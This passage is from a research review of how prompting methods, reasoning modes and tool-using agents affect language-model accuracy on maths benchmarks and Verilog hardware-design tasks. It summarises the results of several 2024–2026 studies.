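Examples worked better if the model had written them itself when prompted with the step-by-step phrase. The team had each model solve the 7,500 training problems this way and kept only the solutions with the right answer. With these examples, Qwen reached 91.6% and Llama 3.1 8B reached 84.4%, slightly more than with the phrase alone.

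The study tested only three models from 2024, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on one benchmark. None is a reasoning model like o1 or R1, so the study provides little evidence about current reasoning models.

### Direct answers that contain reasoning

Researchers usually measure the gain from a chain of thought by comparing a model's accuracy when it uses one with its accuracy when it answers directly. Ariel and colleagues examined 20 such published comparisons. In 16 of them, nothing had stopped the model from reasoning in its supposedly direct answer.

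They therefore compared two ways of getting a direct answer. In the requested baseline, the prompt asks for only the final answer, but the model's reply is not restricted. In the forced baseline, the researchers write the opening of the answer into the model's reply and allow at most 16 more tokens, which leaves no room for reasoning.

One question asks what number Remmy should multiply 10 by to divide it by 2/3. When asked for only the answer, a Qwen3 model explained the rule for dividing by a fraction before correctly giving 3/2, using 84 tokens. When forced to answer directly, it wrote "10 × 3/2", which is wrong because the question asks only for the multiplier. With a chain of thought, it answered correctly again, using 218 tokens.

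The team tested 29 open models of up to 35 billion parameters on GSM8K, MATH-500 (competition problems) and BIG-Bench Hard (logic and language tasks). They used 24 randomly drawn prompt templates and switched off any built-in reasoning mode. On GSM8K and MATH-500, 43% of the requested answers were longer than 16 tokens. On GSM8K alone, the share ranged from 0 to 100% across models.

A long answer may contain no reasoning, so the team had Claude Opus 5 read 2,525 of the answers and checked a sample of its judgements against those of two people. About two-thirds of the long answers to maths questions contained a reasoning step, compared with at most 1% of the short ones. Most of the other long answers only added text, such as a restatement of the question.

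The long answers were also much more accurate. On MATH-500, 38.0% of them were correct, while on the same questions the models scored 17.7% with forced answers and 46.9% with a chain of thought. The requested baseline therefore already included much of the chain-of-thought benefit it was supposed to help measure.

The share of long answers depended on what the prompt said about working. With no instruction about it, every answer on GSM8K was long. When the prompt forbade working "under any circumstances", a third of the answers to maths questions were still long. Average accuracy in the forced baseline stayed between 22.8% and 25.1% regardless of the request.

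### Correcting for the hidden reasoning

The most accurate model in the study was Qwen4-Max, Alibaba's commercial flagship, run with its reasoning mode off. On 398 MATH-500 problems, a chain of thought raised its accuracy by 2.7 points compared with requested answers and by 16.0 points compared with forced ones.

A short calculation accounts for most of this gap. Let C be accuracy with a chain of thought, F accuracy with forced answers and w the share of requested answers that are long. If long answers are as accurate as a chain of thought and short ones as accurate as forced answers, then:

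requested accuracy = w × C + (1 − w) × F

Subtracting this from C gives the gain that a study with a requested baseline should find:

C − requested accuracy = (1 − w) × (C − F)

Qwen4-Max gave long answers to 79% of the problems, so the expected gain is 16.0 × (1 − 0.79) = 3.4 points, close to the 2.7 the team measured. The correction needs only the answer lengths, not a judge or an answer key.

The next table shows how well this works for Qwen4-Max on 100 questions from each benchmark. HotpotQA questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages.

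| Benchmark | Long answers (%) | Gain over forced answers | Gain over requested answers | Gain predicted by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 76 | 6.1 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| MATH-500 | 76 | 15.0 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 39 | 16.2 | 8.0 | 9.9 |
| HotpotQA | 1 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.0 |

The assumptions hold only roughly. On HotpotQA, many answers are long names, so length is a poor sign of reasoning, and the correction did not help across the panel of 29 models. Forcing an answer by starting the model's reply also has side effects. One Qwen model rarely wrote any working when asked for only the answer, yet forcing the answer raised its MATH-500 score from 36.2% to 50.7%, so it evidently changed more than the amount of reasoning.

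### How the baseline changes earlier findings

For about one pair of models in five, the choice of baseline changed which model gained more from a chain of thought. The prompt template mattered much less, since switching between two random templates with the same baseline left the order unchanged for 92 to 96% of pairs. Among six larger models, with up to 675 billion parameters, the choice of baseline also changed the order in 9 of 45 comparisons on the three main benchmarks.

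Some published conclusions held with both baselines, including Sprague and colleagues' finding that a chain of thought helps symbolic tasks more than language tasks. The claim that larger models gain more was less robust. On MATH-500, it held in seven of eight model series with requested answers but in only four with forced ones.

Meincke and colleagues concluded that the instruction helps mainly older and smaller models, which often don't reason by default. This is useful for deciding whether to add the instruction to a prompt, but it is weaker evidence about which models benefit from reasoning, because models that reason unprompted already get part of the benefit without the instruction. The same limitation applies to GPT-4o's gain of about one point from a chain of thought on HumanEval, because the baseline let the model reply freely, so it could already reason there.

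Few-shot examples can raise or lower accuracy, depending on whether the model is free to reason. Ariel and colleagues put five GSM8K questions with answers but no working before the real question. The examples lowered accuracy by 5.67 points when the prompt only requested an answer, but raised it by 2.87 points when the models were forced to answer immediately. With requested answers, the examples cut the share of long answers from 43.7% to 4.0%. They made the models better at answering immediately but mostly stopped them from reasoning, which lowered accuracy by more than the examples improved it. Examples might have shortened R1's reasoning in the same way, but Ariel and colleagues didn't test R1.

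On BIG-Bench Hard, including five examples in the prompt appeared to raise the score by 21.72 points. Most of this gain came from formatting, because the share of answers in the required box rose from 56.0% to 99.0%. When correct answers in the wrong format also counted, the gain shrank to 1.42 points.

Wei and colleagues' original comparisons are probably less affected, because their baseline also used examples with bare answers, which discourage a model from writing out its reasoning.

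### The instruction and the reasoning

Meincke and colleagues' results for o3-mini and o4-mini suggest that telling a model to reason adds little. Reasoning itself, however, substantially improved performance on maths problems in Ariel and colleagues' tests of eight open models with a switchable reasoning mode, seven of them from the Qwen family.

| How the model answered | GSM8K (%) | MATH-500 (%) |
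|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | 43.1 | 39.6 |
| Requested answer | 56.6 | 53.3 |
| Prompted chain of thought, reasoning mode off | 95.5 | 90.2 |
| Reasoning mode on | 84.6 | 85.5 |

Models were roughly twice as accurate with either a chain-of-thought prompt or their reasoning mode as when they were forced to answer without reasoning. The reasoning mode scored lower than the prompt mainly in models that often hit the limit of 30,720 output tokens, because the team counted unfinished answers as wrong. In the other models, the reasoning mode scored close to the prompt on GSM8K and higher on MATH-500.

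Preet and colleagues (2026) similarly found that prompting techniques brought small gains, while switching reasoning on added between 2.10 and 12.74 points, depending on the model. They too used requested answers as the baseline, so reasoning may have contributed more than this.

That contribution is becoming harder to measure in the strongest models. Thinking is always on in Claude Fable 5.2. The forced baseline also requires researchers to write the start of the model's reply, and Anthropic has rejected requests that do this since Claude 4.6. Outside researchers can still compare effort levels, but even the lowest may include some reasoning.

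## 2025-2026: Hardware prompts for reasoning models and agents

On maths problems, newer models gain little from worked examples or from an instruction to reason. These techniques could help more with hardware code, because models have seen less of it and one wrong port name can make a whole design fail. In March 2026 Collini and colleagues tested how 18 models respond to ten kinds of prompt. Seven were commercial, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Pro. The other eleven were open models with 3 to 16 billion parameters, four of them fine-tuned for Verilog.

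The team used two benchmarks: VerilogEval, which relies on testbenches, and VeriThoughts, which relies on formal equivalence checking. Every model wrote 20 answers to each problem with each of these prompts:

1. Plain: the benchmark's own prompt.
2. Structured: software puts the specification in one named field and expects the code in another.
3. Structured with a chain of thought: the model also fills in a reasoning field before the code.
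4. Rewritten: the model first rewrites the specification to make it complete and unambiguous, then writes the module from its own version.
5. Rewritten with a chain of thought.

Each of the five prompts had one version with three solved examples and one without, for a total of ten versions. The examples were the same for every problem: a register with a reset, control logic with several outputs and a reset, and a module with adjustable parameters and clocked signals. Judging by these descriptions, none was a purely combinational circuit.

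### What three fixed examples changed

The table gives pass@1 on VeriThoughts, in percent, for nine of the models.

| Model | Plain, no examples | Plain, three | Structured, no examples | Structured, three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87.0 | 95.6 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 90.2 | 93.1 | 93.6 | 93.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 92.5 | 92.6 | 93.4 | 93.8 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 86.0 | 86.3 | 85.2 | 84.8 |
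| Qwen2.5-14B | 57.9 | 69.1 | 53.6 | 56.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.1 | 16.0 | 48.8 | 48.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 62.9 | 7.0 | 65.8 | 51.4 |
| VeriReason-7B (Verilog) | 59.1 | 28.7 | 66.2 | 66.6 |
| VeriThoughts-7B (Verilog) | 76.4 | 75.3 | 43.3 | 43.1 |

With the plain prompt, examples raised the scores of all seven commercial models, three of them by less than half a point, but lowered the scores of seven of the eleven open models.

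Gemini 3 Pro's 8.6-point gain from examples probably came from the format of its answers, because the structured prompt brought almost the same gain without examples, and adding examples to it changed nothing. Claude Sonnet 4 showed the same pattern. Gemini 3 Flash gained 4.9 points from examples on VeriThoughts but lost 0.4 on VerilogEval, so the examples didn't make it better at hardware design in general.

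Much of the drop in small models' scores also depended on the prompt format. Qwen2.5-3B fell to 7.0% when the examples followed the plain prompt, but only to 51.4% with the structured one. Even in the worst case, it solved 43.3% of the problems at least once in ten attempts, so it could still write many of the designs. Collini and colleagues suspect that longer prompts and conventions specific to the examples confuse small models. Llama 3 had made this kind of mistake in the 2024 tests when it copied a port name from an example.

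### Reasoning steps and rewritten specifications

Adding a reasoning field to the structured prompt lowered pass@1 on VeriThoughts for 12 of the 18 models, mostly by less than five points. It made almost no difference to models that reason unprompted, such as GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-4.1 mini, which doesn't reason unprompted, improved from 67.7% to 71.4% on VerilogEval.

On VeriThoughts, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 scored 67.3% with the plain prompt, 24.9% with the structured format, and 73.8% when the structured format included a reasoning field. The structured format had caused most of the failures that the reasoning field removed, so the gain over the plain prompt was 6.5 points.

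Reasoning can also make a model's answers more varied. On VerilogEval, it lowered the share of problems Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved in one attempt (pass@1) from 36.4% to 33.7%, but raised the share it solved within ten attempts (pass@10) from 46.6% to 55.2%. An engineer with a good testbench could benefit from this by generating several answers and testing each one.

VeriThoughts-7B, a model fine-tuned on Verilog problems with written reasoning, had the largest drop, from 76.4% with the plain prompt to 43.3% with the structured one and 23.8% with the reasoning field. Collini and colleagues think that fine-tuning on one rigid format had weakened its ability to follow other instructions. Its pass@10 with the reasoning field was still 67.9%, so it hadn't simply lost its knowledge of Verilog.

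Rewriting the specification first was the least reliable method. GPT-5 mini fell from 92.5% to 51.4% on VeriThoughts, largely because it added unrequested testbenches that made the evaluation fail. Removing the testbenches brought its results in line with those from other prompts.

Claude Sonnet 4's score also fell on VeriThoughts, from 90.2% to 79.8%, but rose slightly on VerilogEval, from 67.2% to 68.8%. Under the rewriting instruction, the model had to fill in missing details. Details the model makes up may differ from the reference, and formal equivalence checking is more likely than a testbench to catch the difference. This could explain why the same method helped on one benchmark and hurt on the other, though the study didn't test this explanation.

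### The argument for a capacity ceiling

Collini and colleagues conclude that prompting for Verilog has a "capacity ceiling", meaning that no prompt can supply hardware knowledge a model lacks. Their main evidence comes from GEPA, which searches for better prompts automatically. It tries a prompt on a few problems, has another model (here Gemini 3 Pro) study the results and propose a revision, and keeps the versions that do best. The search used 100 problems, plus 25 for validation.

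For Qwen2.5-14B, the search produced a long list of sensible rules, such as how to code a synchronous reset and when to declare a signal as a `reg`. For GPT-4.1 nano, it produced a fragment containing little more than instructions to read the specification, then write the reasoning and the code. Neither prompt clearly beat the structured prompt with a chain of thought, and a longer search didn't help.

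These results show that better general instructions did little for two fairly weak models. They are weaker evidence of a limit on what prompting as a whole can achieve, because the study never matched its examples to the problem. In the HDLCoRe experiments, retrieved examples had raised the smallest model's score by as much as ten points.

Missing knowledge also does not easily explain the gap between one attempt and ten. With the structured prompt and a chain of thought, Qwen2.5-14B had a pass@1 of 48.1% on VerilogEval and a pass@10 of 68.6%, so it could write correct designs for many problems that it often got wrong. Missing knowledge can explain failures on at most 31.4% of the problems, and the rest of its failures come from inconsistency.

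Larger models can score much higher with prompting alone. Gemini 3 Flash, a general-purpose model, scored 90.7% on VerilogEval with the plain prompt, more than twice VeriThoughts-7B's 42.5%. The advice to fine-tune once prompting stops helping therefore matters most to companies that have to run a small model on their own machines.

### Errors that another attempt can fix

Liu and colleagues ran 17 models on the original VerilogEval problems, with ten independent attempts at each problem and no tools or feedback. They split the designs that compiled but failed the testbench by whether the same model had solved the problem in another attempt, to separate inconsistency from never finding the answer. The table gives each group as a percentage of all attempts.

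| Model | Passed | Syntax error | Breaks another language rule | Wrong, but solved in another attempt | Wrong, never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.8 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 2.2 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 6.6 | 10.0 |
| CodeV-R1-7B (Verilog) | 69.7 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 11.5 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 64.4 | 29.3 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 11.9 | 57.4 | 6.5 | 4.4 | 19.7 |

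CodeV-R1 often solves a problem on one attempt and fails it on another. More attempts would therefore help most with its logic errors, provided a testbench is used to pick out the correct version.

Gemini 3 Pro failed far more often because of syntax errors than logic errors. The same model scored about 90% on the newer version of VerilogEval in tests by Collini and colleagues. The prompts and the form of the task differed, so the gap of roughly 25 points reflects how each team asked for and extracted the code more than it reflects the model's ability.

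Liu and colleagues call a problem "unsolvable" for a model if it fails all ten attempts, and argue that such problems reveal gaps in the model's knowledge. Ten attempts are too few to be sure, because a model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt would fail all ten about 60% of the time. The team acknowledges that more attempts could show that some of these problems are solvable.

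Together, the 17 models solved 150 of the 156 problems, while the best single model solved 148. Circuits with memory remained harder than simple wiring or arithmetic. Claude Opus 4.6 passed only 71.7% of the time on a group of problems that included flip-flops, edge detectors and serial interfaces.

### Harder modules

High scores on VerilogEval don't carry over to larger designs. The reference modules in *ChipBench* include parts of processors and modules that connect several others, and they average about 62 lines, compared with 16 in VerilogEval. Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3 Flash both had a pass@1 of 30.74%, the highest of any single model. MAGE, a multi-agent system built on DeepSeek-V3.2, reached 37.41%.

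The benchmark is too small to rank systems with similar scores. It has 44 modules in three categories, weighted equally in the overall score. One category has only six modules, so solving one more of them adds 5.6 points to the overall score.

In its debugging tests, *ChipBench* uses "one-shot" to mean that the prompt includes a recorded waveform of the faulty circuit. The prompt contains no solved example, so these results don't measure the effect of few-shot prompting.

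*FinHardBench* (Fu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested six models on designing 33 hardware modules for financial trading, including market-data decoders and option-pricing circuits. With only the specification in the prompt, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each produced working designs in 61% of attempts, and the other four models did so in 19 to 46%. Across all six models, 206 of 594 attempts produced a circuit that could be synthesized and laid out on a chip but computed the wrong result.

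Adding detail to the prompt might not have fixed some of these failures. On the option-pricing tasks, models often used a different algorithm from the one named in the specification. In a small pilot, coding agents solved tasks that models had failed with a single prompt, including two trading indicators that need efficient division.

### Tools and the five-step prompt

An agent can compile and simulate its code, then revise it. Ho, Ren and Khailany (2025), in *VerilogCoder*, gave an early demonstration of how much this can help. Their system first plans the design and attaches the relevant signals and state transitions to each step of the plan. One agent writes the code, and another debugs it as follows:

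1. It runs the testbench, which reports the wrong output signals and when they first went wrong.
2. A tracing tool follows a wrong output back through the code to the signals it was computed from, and shows their values over time.
3. The agent changes the code and runs the testbench again.

With GPT-4 Turbo, VerilogCoder solved 94.2% of the problems in VerilogEval, while GPT-4 Turbo alone had solved at most 60.3%. The debugging agent used the same testbench that determined the final score, so the result shows how well it could repair a design against a known test. An engineer with only a specification would have to write that test first.

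Yubeaton, Garg and Hegde (2026), in *Exploring the Agentic Frontier of Verilog Code Generation*, compared models with and without tools on CVDP, a harder benchmark of design and debugging tasks. Without tools, a model received all the project's files in one prompt. The agent received only the task and had to find the files, edit them, and decide when it was finished. A revised system prompt told it to do this in five steps:

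1. List and read every file.
2. Write out a plan.
3. Make only the planned changes.
4. Check the result with the available tools.
5. Declare the task complete once the checks pass.

The table gives pass@1, in percent, on the CVDP problems designed for agents.

| Model | No tools | Basic agent | Agent with five-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.39 | 42.39 | 47.61 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 41.96 | 45.65 | – |
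| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.74 | 43.48 | – |
| Kimi K2.5 | 34.05 | 21.74 | 25.00 |
| GLM-4.7 | 27.17 | 28.26 | 27.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.39 | 16.30 | 20.65 |

Tools helped GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 but hurt Gemini 3.1 Pro and especially Kimi K2.5. With the five-step prompt, Gemini returned to its level without tools. Its 58.61% score on CVDP's other problems doesn't show the effect of tools, because those are different tasks.

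The five-step prompt may have worked mainly by preventing crashes. Gemini's share of crashed runs fell from 9.1% to 1.7%, a 7.4-point drop, while its score rose 5.2 points. Reading every file also gave the agent information that the model without tools already had. The revision also changed some of the tools, partly because long simulation output had overflowed the model's context in one run, so the improvement can't be attributed to the prompt's wording alone.

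Agents simulated their code more often in successful runs than in failed ones. With the five-step prompt, Gemini used the simulator in 64.2% of successful runs and 40.9% of failed ones, though this doesn't prove that simulation caused the success. GLM-4.7 used the simulator in 96.7% of its runs with the basic agent, yet tools raised its score by only about one point. Yubeaton and colleagues suspect that the model made poor use of the results.

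### Newer scores and executable plans

By September 2026, agents had nearly solved the older benchmarks. *BEHAVE* (Wu, Gokmen and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Terra solved 99.4% of VerilogEval, 98.0% of RTLLM and 95.7% of one category of CVDP. The team had first corrected inconsistencies in the specifications, so these figures aren't directly comparable with earlier ones. On a new set of 60 larger tasks, GPT-5.6 Terra solved 85.0% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 88.3%.

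In this system, the agent writes both a Verilog module and a short program that describes what the module should compute but leaves out most of its timing. The agent tests them against each other and revises whichever seems wrong. The program serves partly as a written plan, but a computer can run it to find where it disagrees with the Verilog.

Wu and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna completed more designs when it wrote a second version of each design alongside the Verilog than when it wrote only Verilog. Success rose further, and costs fell, when a separate tool generated the test inputs and compared the two versions. Because both versions can contain the same mistake, the final evaluation uses a reference that the agent never sees.

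### Feedback about stored values

A test that checks only outputs may not reveal a hardware fault until long after it occurs. *AIChipBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a circuit that stores a result for later use. A faulty design may store the same result twice if the next part of the circuit is busy. In a small test design with this fault, the stored data was wrong from the second step, the numerical outputs from the fifth, and the chosen word from the sixth.

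The benchmark asks agents to build circuits that run small language models. To measure the effect of feedback, the team gave four agents the same tasks under three conditions, with equal limits on time, tool calls and output. When a test failed in the first condition, the agent learned only which outputs were wrong. In the second, it also learned that some stored value was wrong. In the third, it learned where the first wrong stored value was and what it should have been. The team then used hidden tests to decide whether to accept the finished design.

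| Feedback | Designs accepted, of 384 | Storage faults found | Storage faults repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs only | 144 | – | – |
| Also that a stored value is wrong | 208 | 142 of 169 | 87 of 169 |
| Location and correct value of the first error | 295 | 151 of 166 | 123 of 166 |

The most detailed feedback raised the acceptance rate by 25.0 to 46.9 percentage points over output-only feedback in all 12 combinations of agent and task. It also cut agent time per accepted design from 13.4 to 6.5 hours. Agents often found a storage fault without being given its location, but they were much more likely to repair it when they had the location.

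Detail mattered much less in the Python experiments of 2023, probably because the programs were short and errors usually showed up close to their cause, whereas the decoder circuits take thousands of lines and carry errors from one step to the next.

This feedback depends on a reference that defines every stored value exactly. Most projects don't start with one, and a design that stores its data differently could be correct without matching the reference. Where one exists, the feedback can improve an agent's work far more than any change to a prompt's wording reported for hardware so far.

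Agents also did better when they started from a working design. On four of the larger targets, they succeeded in 408 of 704 attempts when adapting an existing accelerator, compared with 239 of 704 when they had only module interfaces and some components. The existing design is a little like an example in a few-shot prompt, but the agent can also keep most of the design's code.

Passing the hidden tests didn't guarantee a correct circuit. Wang and colleagues retested 69 accepted designs on new inputs and conditions, and 45 failed within the number of steps covered by the original tests. Most of these failures occurred when memory responded slowly or when the circuit was reset after it had done some work.

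### An agent on a working cryptography chip

Experience from a real project supports the same conclusion. In *AI-Assisted Design of a Post-Quantum Cryptographic Accelerator*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) logged 232 tasks over six months while Claude models helped design a circuit for a reconfigurable chip. The agent succeeded at 71.6% of the tasks. Its success rate was 85% for documentation and 74% for debugging, but only 53% for synthesis and optimisation, and 50% for integrating the design and getting the physical chip to work.

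Park and colleagues attribute the difference to what the agent could observe. It could read code, error messages and simulation results, but some faults were visible only in the physical chip. This explanation is plausible, but the study did not measure the effect, because the tasks also differed in difficulty and no comparison let the agent see more of the hardware.

The prompts were usually one to three sentences long, followed by output from a tool or the chip. Most of the guidance was in files that the software loaded into every session. One file of about 480 lines described the project and its rules. Another 21 files, added as the project went on, recorded lessons from past failures, such as a warning that even an unused port could upset the timing of a nearly full chip. The study doesn't show how much the files helped, since the agent never worked without them.

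A person reviewed everything before it went to the simulator or the chip, and about half of the tracked outputs needed corrections. The finished design passed all 779,945 randomised checks. An earlier version skipped part of a required check but still passed all of its fixed tests. The fault appeared only when one signature needed five attempts.

### Examples can stop an agent from acting

Few-shot prompts can also affect whether an agent uses its tools at all. In *Benchmarking AI Agents for Hardware Design Automation via MCP Tool Calling*, Liparulo and Pierri (2026) gave seven open models 14 tools for building hardware components, adding ports and connecting them. They measured the share of required tool calls each agent completed correctly.

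Adding worked examples to the system prompt changed the average for five of the models by at most 0.04. But the average fell from 0.956 to 0.571 for Gemma 4 31B, and from 0.731 to 0.179 for the smaller Gemma 4 E4B. Both made fewer wrong calls too, so they had mostly stopped making calls, though the study doesn't establish why.

Detailed tool descriptions helped more reliably than examples. When the team cut each description to a single sentence, the server rejected more calls from every model, and the failure rate roughly doubled for most models. The full descriptions explained what each value meant and when a call would fail, while an example can show this for only one case.

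### Searching for prompts and tools together

GEPA changed only the wording of a prompt. *Automatic Harness Evolution for Hardware Design Verification* (Seyoum and Mittur, 2026) describes a search over the whole setup around a model, including its instructions, search tools, reading limits and rules for when to stop. One model proposed changes to the setup, while another, with fixed weights, tried to find the causes of 12 failures in a company's hardware projects. The table shows results for Kimi K3, with five attempts at each failure.

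| Setup | Attempts finished, of 60 | Attempts correct, of 60 | Failures explained at least once, of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34 | 17 | 5 |
| Search limited to text already seen | 58 | 20 | 9 |
| The same, with more evidence gathered at once | 60 | 21 | 10 |

The two new setups were much better at getting the agent to finish than at getting it to the right answer. The original setup was correct in half of its finished attempts, and the new ones in only about a third. The new setups also finished cases that the original had never completed, so their lower rate doesn't mean they reasoned worse.

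The improvements weren't fully cumulative either. The final setup solved two cases that the previous one had missed, but failed one that the previous one had solved. Together, the two setups explained 11 of the 12 failures. The search used the same 12 cases as the test, which should have favoured the new setups. In a separate experiment with DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best setup raised the average score on four validation cases from 0.375 to 0.725, but it did no better than the original setup when the team reran all 12 cases.

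Longer instructions also didn't guarantee that the model would follow them. One rule required the agent to list the exact text it would search for, and the team confirmed that the rule was in the prompt. In one successful attempt, the agent found the fault without listing the text.

Automatic search did better on CVDP, where the agent could use compiler and simulator messages to repair its code. Across 142 tasks, the setup that the search found produced 35.6% more working designs, in relative terms, than the original setup. Seyoum and Mittur treat CVDP as a separate case study because its tasks, tools and scoring all differed from those in the company's projects.
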